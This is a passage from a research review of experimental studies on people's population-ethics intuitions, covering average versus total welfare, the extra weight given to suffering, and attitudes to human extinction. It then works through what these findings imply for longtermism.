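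With newcomers at ±90, 17% of participants chose 1 and 16% chose 7, the two most extreme answers. The researchers take this to show that most people mix the two principles. But the scale measures how much better one civilization is than the other, and a strict averagist could reasonably call a five-point difference in the average a small improvement and answer 3. We therefore can't infer from these figures how many people hold a pure view.

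### Gut reactions and considered answers

In Studies 3c and 3d, the instruction to think "long and hard" moved answers towards totalism by about 0.3 to 0.6 points on the seven-point scale, and thinking style accounted for roughly 2% of the variation in answers. When the researchers tested happy and unhappy populations separately in Study 3d, the shift was statistically significant for happy populations (p = .04) but not for unhappy ones (p = .51). Participants who had reflected still tended to favor adding the people at −90.

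Reflection seems to do more than make people more moderate, which would pull the averages towards 4. In the comparison with 100,000 people at ±90, gut reactions already favored the better total, and reflection moved judgments further in that direction.

A more serious problem is that the two principles weren't equally easy to apply. In Study 3c, participants could read off the average levels but had to multiply to get the totals. Caviola and colleagues say that their results don't show that intuition always favors averages, and that the effect might reverse where totals are easier to see. Ease of calculation is a weaker explanation for Study 3d, where the average of a mixed population also takes some work. An experiment that displayed the totals and left participants to calculate the averages would help settle this, and seems cheap to run.

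The researchers also connect the averagist tendency to proportion dominance, people's greater sensitivity to proportions than to absolute numbers. They cite a 2006 experiment by Bartels in which participants preferred saving 225 out of 300 people to saving 230 out of 900. That effect also weakens with reflection. People may also replace the question about a population with an easier one about how good it would be to live one life with the same mixture of feelings. This would lead them to consider average happiness but not population size, since a single life has no population size.

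*Concrete Over Abstract* (Schoenegger and Grodeck, 2022) gives a reason to doubt that people would give up their averagist choices if someone pointed out the contradiction. In the experiment, 543 people on Prolific endorsed or rejected general principles of population ethics and judged specific cases. When the two conflicted, participants could withdraw the principle, revise the judgment about the case, or leave the conflict unresolved. They were significantly more likely to withdraw the principle. Participants who saw the cases first were also less likely to endorse either of the experiment's two utilitarian principles.

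This matters for Study 3d because the general question produced sensible-looking answers and the concrete cases produced disturbing ones. If participants behaved as they did in Schoenegger and Grodeck's experiment, many would keep the disturbing answers. I'm not sure they would, since few people would be comfortable learning that they had chosen to add 1,000 lives of near-torture. But nobody seems to have confronted participants with this conflict, and telling them to think hard doesn't show how they would resolve it.

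### Other ways of measuring the same views

Earlier experiments in *Making people happy or making happy people?* (Spears, 2017) also found that people value both population size and average income. Participants chose between smaller populations with higher average incomes and larger ones with lower average incomes, and they were more likely to choose a population when it was made larger. Caviola and colleagues point out that income is only a rough stand-in for happiness.

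Spears also had participants rank populations of "10 billion" or "many more" people with bad, good or excellent lives. For excellent lives, 46% ranked the larger population higher, and for good lives only 35% did. For bad lives, 69% ranked the smaller population higher. This is the same asymmetry as in Study 3a, and concern about overpopulation may again explain it, since some participants again mentioned overpopulation in their comments. A strict averagist would be indifferent to size when the quality of life was the same, but only 12% of participants were.

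Allanson and Robson (2024), in *Estimating Public Preferences on Population Health Ethics*, tried to work out the view of each participant individually. The journal *Social Choice and Welfare* has since published the study as *Experimental estimation of preferences on population health ethics* (2026). In 22 rounds, 115 British adults divided a budget between two groups of people, which determined everyone's health on a scale from 0 to 100. In twelve of the rounds one group did not exist yet, and participants first decided whether to create it. Allanson and Robson then fitted a welfare function to each person's choices:

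*W* = *N*<sup>β</sup>(*h* − *τ*)

Here *N* is the number of people, and *h* is the level of health that, if everyone had it, would be just as good as the actual distribution. For someone who doesn't mind inequality, *h* is the average, and the more someone minds inequality, the closer *h* gets to the health of the worst-off. The exponent *β* distinguishes total from average welfare. If *β* is 1, value grows in proportion to population size, and if it is 0, size doesn't matter. The critical level *τ* is the constant that critical-level theories subtract. If everyone's health is 30, *β* is 1 and *τ* is 20, each additional person at 30 adds 10 to the value.

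Among the 79 participants whose choices the model fitted better than chance, the most common combination was *β* = 1 and *τ* = 0, which described 31 people (39.2%). Overall, 63.3% maximized total welfare, 21.5% average welfare and 15.2% something in between.

Those 31 people are not totalists in the usual sense, because nearly all participants were strongly averse to inequality. Adding a fourth person with a health level of 10 to a population of three at 40, 60 and 50 raises total health from 150 to 160. But with the median participant's inequality aversion (*β* = 1 and *τ* = 0), *W* falls from about 124 to 42 (a calculation for this report), because *h* drops from about 41 to about 10. Allanson and Robson's model predicted that none of the 79 would choose to add this person if they could stop at three. So a critical level of zero doesn't mean that these participants would welcome every life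 with positive health.

The critical level, *τ*, can't be estimated from the choices of someone who maximizes average welfare. For such a person *β* is 0, so *W* is just *h* − *τ*, and *τ* cancels out whenever two populations are compared. Allanson and Robson nonetheless report a positive critical level for 94.1% of this group. When the group is left out, participants with a critical level of zero outnumber those with a positive one by 44.3% to 34.2% of the sample.

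Still, individual estimates are more informative than averages, because Caviola and colleagues' intermediate ratings could come from people who each compromise between average and total welfare, or from a mix of people who favor one or the other. In Allanson and Robson's data most people are at one end or the other, which favors the second explanation, although twelve yes-or-no decisions per person is little data for estimating *β*, *τ* and a measure of random error. Their screen also displayed the total, average and minimum health, so participants didn't have to calculate anything, and most of them favored the higher total. The difficulty of multiplication may therefore have contributed to the averagist answers in Study 3c, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure. And because the health scale stops at 0, the British study can't show whether people would still add lives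 of suffering to raise an average.

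## What the findings imply for longtermism and for preventing extinction

Longtermists who want to prevent human extinction usually argue that extinction would prevent a very large number of good lives. The strength of this argument depends on how much weight suffering deserves. Suppose a share *q* of future people are happy, the rest are unhappy, the two feelings are equally intense, and suffering counts *w* times as much as happiness. Each future person then adds *q* − *w*(1 − *q*) on average, measured in happy lives. The value of the whole future is this amount times the number of future people, so it is positive only if *q* is above *w*/(1 + *w*).

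| *w* | Where the weight comes from | Happy share needed to break even | Value per person if 60% are happy | Value per person if 80% are happy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Equal weighing | 50% | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 1.6 | Study 1c | 62% | −0.04 | 0.48 |
| 3.1 | Study 1a | 76% | −0.64 | 0.18 |
| 100 | Preliminary button study | 99% | −39.4 | −19.2 |

If 80% of future people are happy, the future is worth a fifth less under the weight from Study 1c than under equal weighing, and 70% less under the weight from Study 1a. If only 60% are happy, a *w* of 1.6 is enough to make the future slightly bad overall. The gap between the two valuations grows with the number of people. With a trillion future people, 60% of them happy, equal weighing gives a gain equivalent to 200 billion happy lives, and a *w* of 1.6 gives a loss equivalent to 40 billion.

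The experiments provide no estimate of *q*, and the table inherits all the problems with converting participants' answers into a single *w*.

### Survival and quality

The Sentience Institute distinguishes population risks, which affect how many individuals the future contains, from quality risks, which affect how well they live. Extinction is the most extreme population risk.

In the model, cutting the probability of extinction by one percentage point gains 1% of the future's value. Raising the happy share by one percentage point gains 0.01 × (1 + *w*) per person, because each person affected moves from −*w* to +1. If 80% of future people are happy and humanity will very probably survive anyway, the improvement in quality is worth about 3.3 times as much as the reduction in risk under equal weighing (*w* = 1). The ratio rises to 5.4 when *w* is 1.6 and to about 23 when *w* is 3.1. When *w*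 is 100, survival has negative value, so only the improvement in quality is worth anything.

These ratios compare equal percentage-point changes, but one change may cost far more to achieve than the other. Extinction is also permanent, while an improvement is worth this much only if it lasts as long as humanity does. Still, a higher *w* favors work on quality. The Sentience Institute recommends something similar, making sure that the future is worth living in before humanity colonizes the universe, which it calls "cautious longtermism".

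### When happy lives add little or nothing

The model assumes that happy future people add value. Under the intuition of neutrality they don't, so the main longtermist reason for preventing extinction disappears. The asymmetry seems to imply that extinction would be better than any future that contains anyone unhappy, however good everyone else's life was. If happy lives count as zero, each future person is worth −*w*(1 − *q*) on average, which is negative if anyone is unhappy.

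Mogensen argues in *Do not go gentle* that this inference misunderstands the kind of neutrality involved. The mistake seems to be counting a neutral happy life as zero in a sum, because, as Broome points out, "neither better nor worse" can't mean "equally good". A future with many happy people and some unhappy ones might then be neither better nor worse than extinction. This blocks the argument for extinction, but it also means that the welfare of future people gives little reason to prevent extinction. In *The intuition of neutrality and consequentialist thinking*, by contrast, Pettersson (2013) finds it hard to interpret the intuition in a way that gives governments no reason to favor an empty future.

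Under averagism, the number of people matters little. Suppose 100 billion people have lived so far, with an average welfare of +10. Adding a trillion people at +20 raises the average across all of history to about 19.1, and adding ten trillion raises it to 19.9. The extra nine trillion good lives add less than one point to the average. Averagism also implies that a future at −40 would be an improvement on a past at −50, which is the same judgment participants made in Study 3d.

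The effects are larger if additional happy people add less and less value. Suppose happy lives count fully up to 10 billion and not at all beyond that, while every unhappy life counts fully and *w* is 1. If 80% of people are happy, a future of 10 billion people is worth 8 − 2 = 6 billion happy lives. A future of 100 billion people is worth 10 − 20 = −10 billion, even though the average life is just as good. On these assumptions, any future with more than 50 billion people is bad overall.

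### Three readings of the results

Caviola and colleagues think it is too early to draw practical conclusions, but they suggest that many people may support a broadly totalist view, especially after careful reflection. On this view, it would be extremely good for vast numbers of happy people to exist and extremely bad for vast numbers of unhappy people to exist. The view also implies that future people should get much more weight in moral decisions than they do now, because they could vastly outnumber people alive today.

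Participants valued adding a happy person, and thinking hard moved their answers towards totalism, but not very far. After reflection, the average rating across the three comparisons in Study 3d was still on the averagist side of the midpoint, at 3.91 for happy populations and 3.03 for unhappy ones. The totalist reading is also weakest for large populations, where the case for longtermism most depends on it. In Study 3a, participants slightly preferred 1 billion happy people to 10 billion.

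Magnus Vinding of the Center for Reducing Suffering instead infers from the asymmetric scope sensitivity in Study 3a that people generally consider it more valuable to prevent a very large miserable population than to create a very large happy one. Vinding expects this to hold, and perhaps become more pronounced, for the trillions of people who might exist if humanity settles space, but acknowledges that nobody has tested such numbers. Vinding also cites a 2017 Future of Life Institute survey of 14,866 people, in which about a third ranked "minimizing suffering" as the most important aim for a future civilization, more than chose any other aim.

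The modest version of this claim fits the data fairly well, because the asymmetry remains after correcting for participants' general attitude to population size. The extrapolation to trillions is much weaker, because the same correction removes the asymmetry's apparent growth. There are two further problems:

- Each participant in Study 3a judged either happy or unhappy civilizations, so nobody chose between preventing a huge unhappy one and creating a huge happy one.
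- The averagist choices in Study 3d conflict with it, since someone trying to minimize the worst outcomes wouldn't add people in near-maximal suffering.

Bruers questions whether people really reject neutrality and the asymmetry, which suggests reading the findings more cautiously. Reinstein reports that Bruers suspects people may hold the asymmetry more strongly when it would help them avoid a repugnant conclusion. Bruers proposes testing whether people still prefer population A to population B once a third population is added as an option and they learn what their principles imply. This matters for extinction because real policies involve many possible futures, not just one extra person in an otherwise neutral world.

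No experiment has tested this, so the objection is hard to assess. Spears's surveys count against it, since the strict asymmetry was also rare there, in a very different context. But the belief that happy lives have value may be weakly held. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 ("definitely not better") to 7 ("definitely better"). Someone who holds the intuition of neutrality should answer 1, so few participants can have held it confidently, but many were evidently unsure.

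### What people say about extinction

Schubert and colleagues also asked the same 183 people directly about extinction. 78% considered human extinction bad, and on average they felt strongly that humanity should prevent it (6.01 out of 7). Those who expected a better future considered extinction worse (a correlation of 0.51), as the model would predict.

Schubert and colleagues adapted a thought experiment by Parfit to find out how bad people consider extinction. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and 100% dying. The first difference is four times as large in immediate deaths, but only extinction destroys the whole future, so anyone who cares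 mainly about future lives should choose the second. The researchers describe people who choose the second as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

| Version of the question | British public | US public | Oxford students | People working to reduce existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further information | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% | 35% | | |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | | |
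| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | | |
| Survivors' descendants have a utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues recruited the 71 people in the last column through effective altruism and existential risk groups and included those who named existential risk as their top cause, so not all of them necessarily work on it. The percentages leave out everyone who ranked the outcomes differently, including a third of the Oxford students who received no further information.

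Without prompting, most people don't judge extinction as a longtermist would. Schubert and colleagues think this is partly because people focus on the victims and neglect what comes afterwards. The reminder roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad, which supports this explanation. The sterilization version is harder to reconcile with totalism. Nobody dies in it, and only universal sterility ends humanity, but most people still considered the first difference greater. This may be partly because being unable to have children is itself a serious harm.

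The utopian version is the most informative about neutrality because it stipulates that nobody experiences sadness any more, so *q* is close to 1 and the suffering weight hardly matters. In this version, most participants considered the loss of the future worse than the deaths of 80% of humanity. That seems inconsistent with neutrality about future happy lives, but participants may instead have cared about human knowledge and culture, which the description of extinction said would all be lost forever.

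*On the survival of humanity* (2017) develops this alternative philosophically. It contrasts two views of why humanity should survive. On the first, humanity should survive because more happy lives are better. On the second, humanity has final value, meaning value that doesn't depend on what it is useful for, and sustaining it is the right response to that value. Someone who holds the second view could be neutral about creating happy people and still consider extinction terrible.

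There is some evidence that people think this way. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues asked people to compare a long human history with a small population to a short one with a large population. For example, 1 million people might live at a time for 300,000 years, or 1 billion might live at a time for 300 years. Both histories contain 300 billion years of human life, with the same level of happiness. People preferred the longer history. The researchers planned a follow-up to test whether knowing that humanity will continue gives people a greater sense of meaning.

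A dislike of crowded worlds could produce the same preference, since the shorter history has a thousand times as many people alive at once. But the result also suggests a more sympathetic reading of Study 3a. The median ideal size of 1.5 million need not reflect indifference to large numbers, because the civilization would last for millions of years. If people live for 75 years, 1.5 million people at a time add up to 20 billion lives every million years. Participants may object to very large populations at any one time without objecting to a very large number of lives spread over a long history. This would support preventing extinction, but would give much less support to filling the galaxy with people.

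How much priority people give to preventing extinction is a separate question from how bad they think it is. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies with 2,147 participants in the United States and China. Participants wanted society to spend far more on preventing extinction but considered it only one of several important issues. The median American put the probability of extinction this century at 5%, and thought it would have to be around 30% for prevention to become the highest priority.

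If people multiplied probability by badness, a threshold of 30% would mean they consider extinction about 3.3 times as bad as a top-priority problem that is certain to happen. A totalist who expects trillions of good lives would put that ratio many orders of magnitude higher, and would consider a 5% risk more than enough to make preventing extinction a top priority. Most people probably don't reason this way, so the calculation only shows how far their priorities are from those of strong longtermism.

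The estimate of 5% isn't very solid either. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an earlier survey in which the lowest possible answer was 1% and a probability of 2 in 10 was labelled "slight possibility". Answer options like these can easily move the median when people have no firm opinion.

Coleman and colleagues also found that reasoned arguments did little to change how important people thought it was to prevent extinction. This seems to conflict with the large effects in Schubert and colleagues' study. The likely explanation is that the utopian version changed the facts of the scenario, whereas people who read an argument about the real world can keep their own expectations about the future. People may also accept that extinction would be uniquely bad and still think other problems are more urgent.

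### Whether lay intuitions are evidence about value

Participants' answers were inconsistent in several places, and Caviola and colleagues warn against drawing normative conclusions directly from them. They suggest two ways of handling these inconsistencies. One is debunking, which means discounting an intuition after showing that it comes from an unreliable psychological process. The other is to accept that people are conflicted and to remain uncertain about which theory is right.

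The averagist choices in Study 3d are relatively easy to debunk, because participants rejected averagism when asked about it in general terms, and proportion dominance offers an explanation of the choices that has nothing to do with value. The extra weight participants gave to suffering is harder to debunk. Negativity bias may well have an evolutionary origin, but so presumably does the attraction of happiness, and a debunker would have to explain why evolution distorted one judgment and not the other.

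Remaining uncertain about *w* is also a problem, because the expected value of the future can depend on the unit used to compare the views. Suppose someone is 95% confident that *w* is 1, gives a 5% chance to its being 100, and expects 80% of future people to be happy. If both views are measured in happy lives, the expected value of a future person is 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × (−19.2) = −0.39, so a small credence in an extreme view makes the whole future look bad. If they are measured in unhappy lives, −19.2 becomes −0.192 and the expected value is +0.56. Philosophers have proposed ways of putting rival theories on a common scale, but the experiments can't determine which one is right. Averaging the weights of different participants has the same problem.

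In *Evaluation 2 of "Population ethical intuitions"* (2025), an anonymous evaluator for The Unjournal raises the more basic objection that the experiments' utilitarian framework leaves out crucial parts of human flourishing, which makes the studies less valid. Caviola and colleagues partly concede this, noting that Van Gogh's life may have contained more suffering than happiness and still have been worth living because of what he achieved. If people think of future lives this way, the future could be worth having even where the model gives it a negative value.

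Reinstein quotes two of the evaluator's other objections:

- People adapt to good and bad circumstances, so fixed levels such as +100 and −50 don't correspond to lived experience.
- Participants had no experience of choosing between populations and no payment for answering well, so their answers may reflect social norms or what seemed appropriate to say.

The objection about adaptation is less convincing, because a scenario can stipulate how people feel after they have adapted. The objection about social norms is more damaging here than it first appears. The evaluator notes that it affects only baseline values, not differences between experimental conditions, but the model depends on those baseline values, such as the share of happy people at which a world breaks even. The objection may therefore undermine a *w* of 1.6, though not the reflection effect. The evaluator also doubts that the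 studies show much about how people value future populations relative to current ones.

One reply is that philosophers rely on intuitions too, usually their own. *Zika, contraception and the non‐identity problem*, which surveyed the public on a related puzzle, argues for using lay intuitions as a counterbalance. If most people reject a conclusion that philosophers reach, this may be a reason to re-examine the philosophers' reasoning. John Rawls called this back-and-forth between theory and judgment reflective equilibrium. But it normally gives more weight to considered judgments than to first impressions, and quick answers to an online survey are mostly first impressions.

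Lay intuitions are better evidence about what common sense is than about what is right. For example, McMahan's claim that the asymmetry matches common sense is empirical, so surveys can test it even if participants are poor judges of ethics. A philosopher who argues for the asymmetry by saying that nearly everyone finds it compelling has to explain Spears's results.

Vinding also gives a democratic reason to care about popular views. If political institutions represented people's preferences about the future, Vinding argues, they would give preventing huge miserable populations a higher priority than creating huge happy ones. Vinding doesn't claim that this would make the priority correct, only that it would have more democratic legitimacy. An average view may be nobody's view, but that matters less here because a government has to settle on one policy even when citizens disagree. But voters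 don't make decisions by averaging ratings, and judgments about which world is better don't show what people want their government to do. Schubert and colleagues put that question more directly to 183 Americans, who on average considered funding work to reduce extinction risk more important than funding other areas of government, such as education and health care (5.43 out of 7, where 4 meant equally important).
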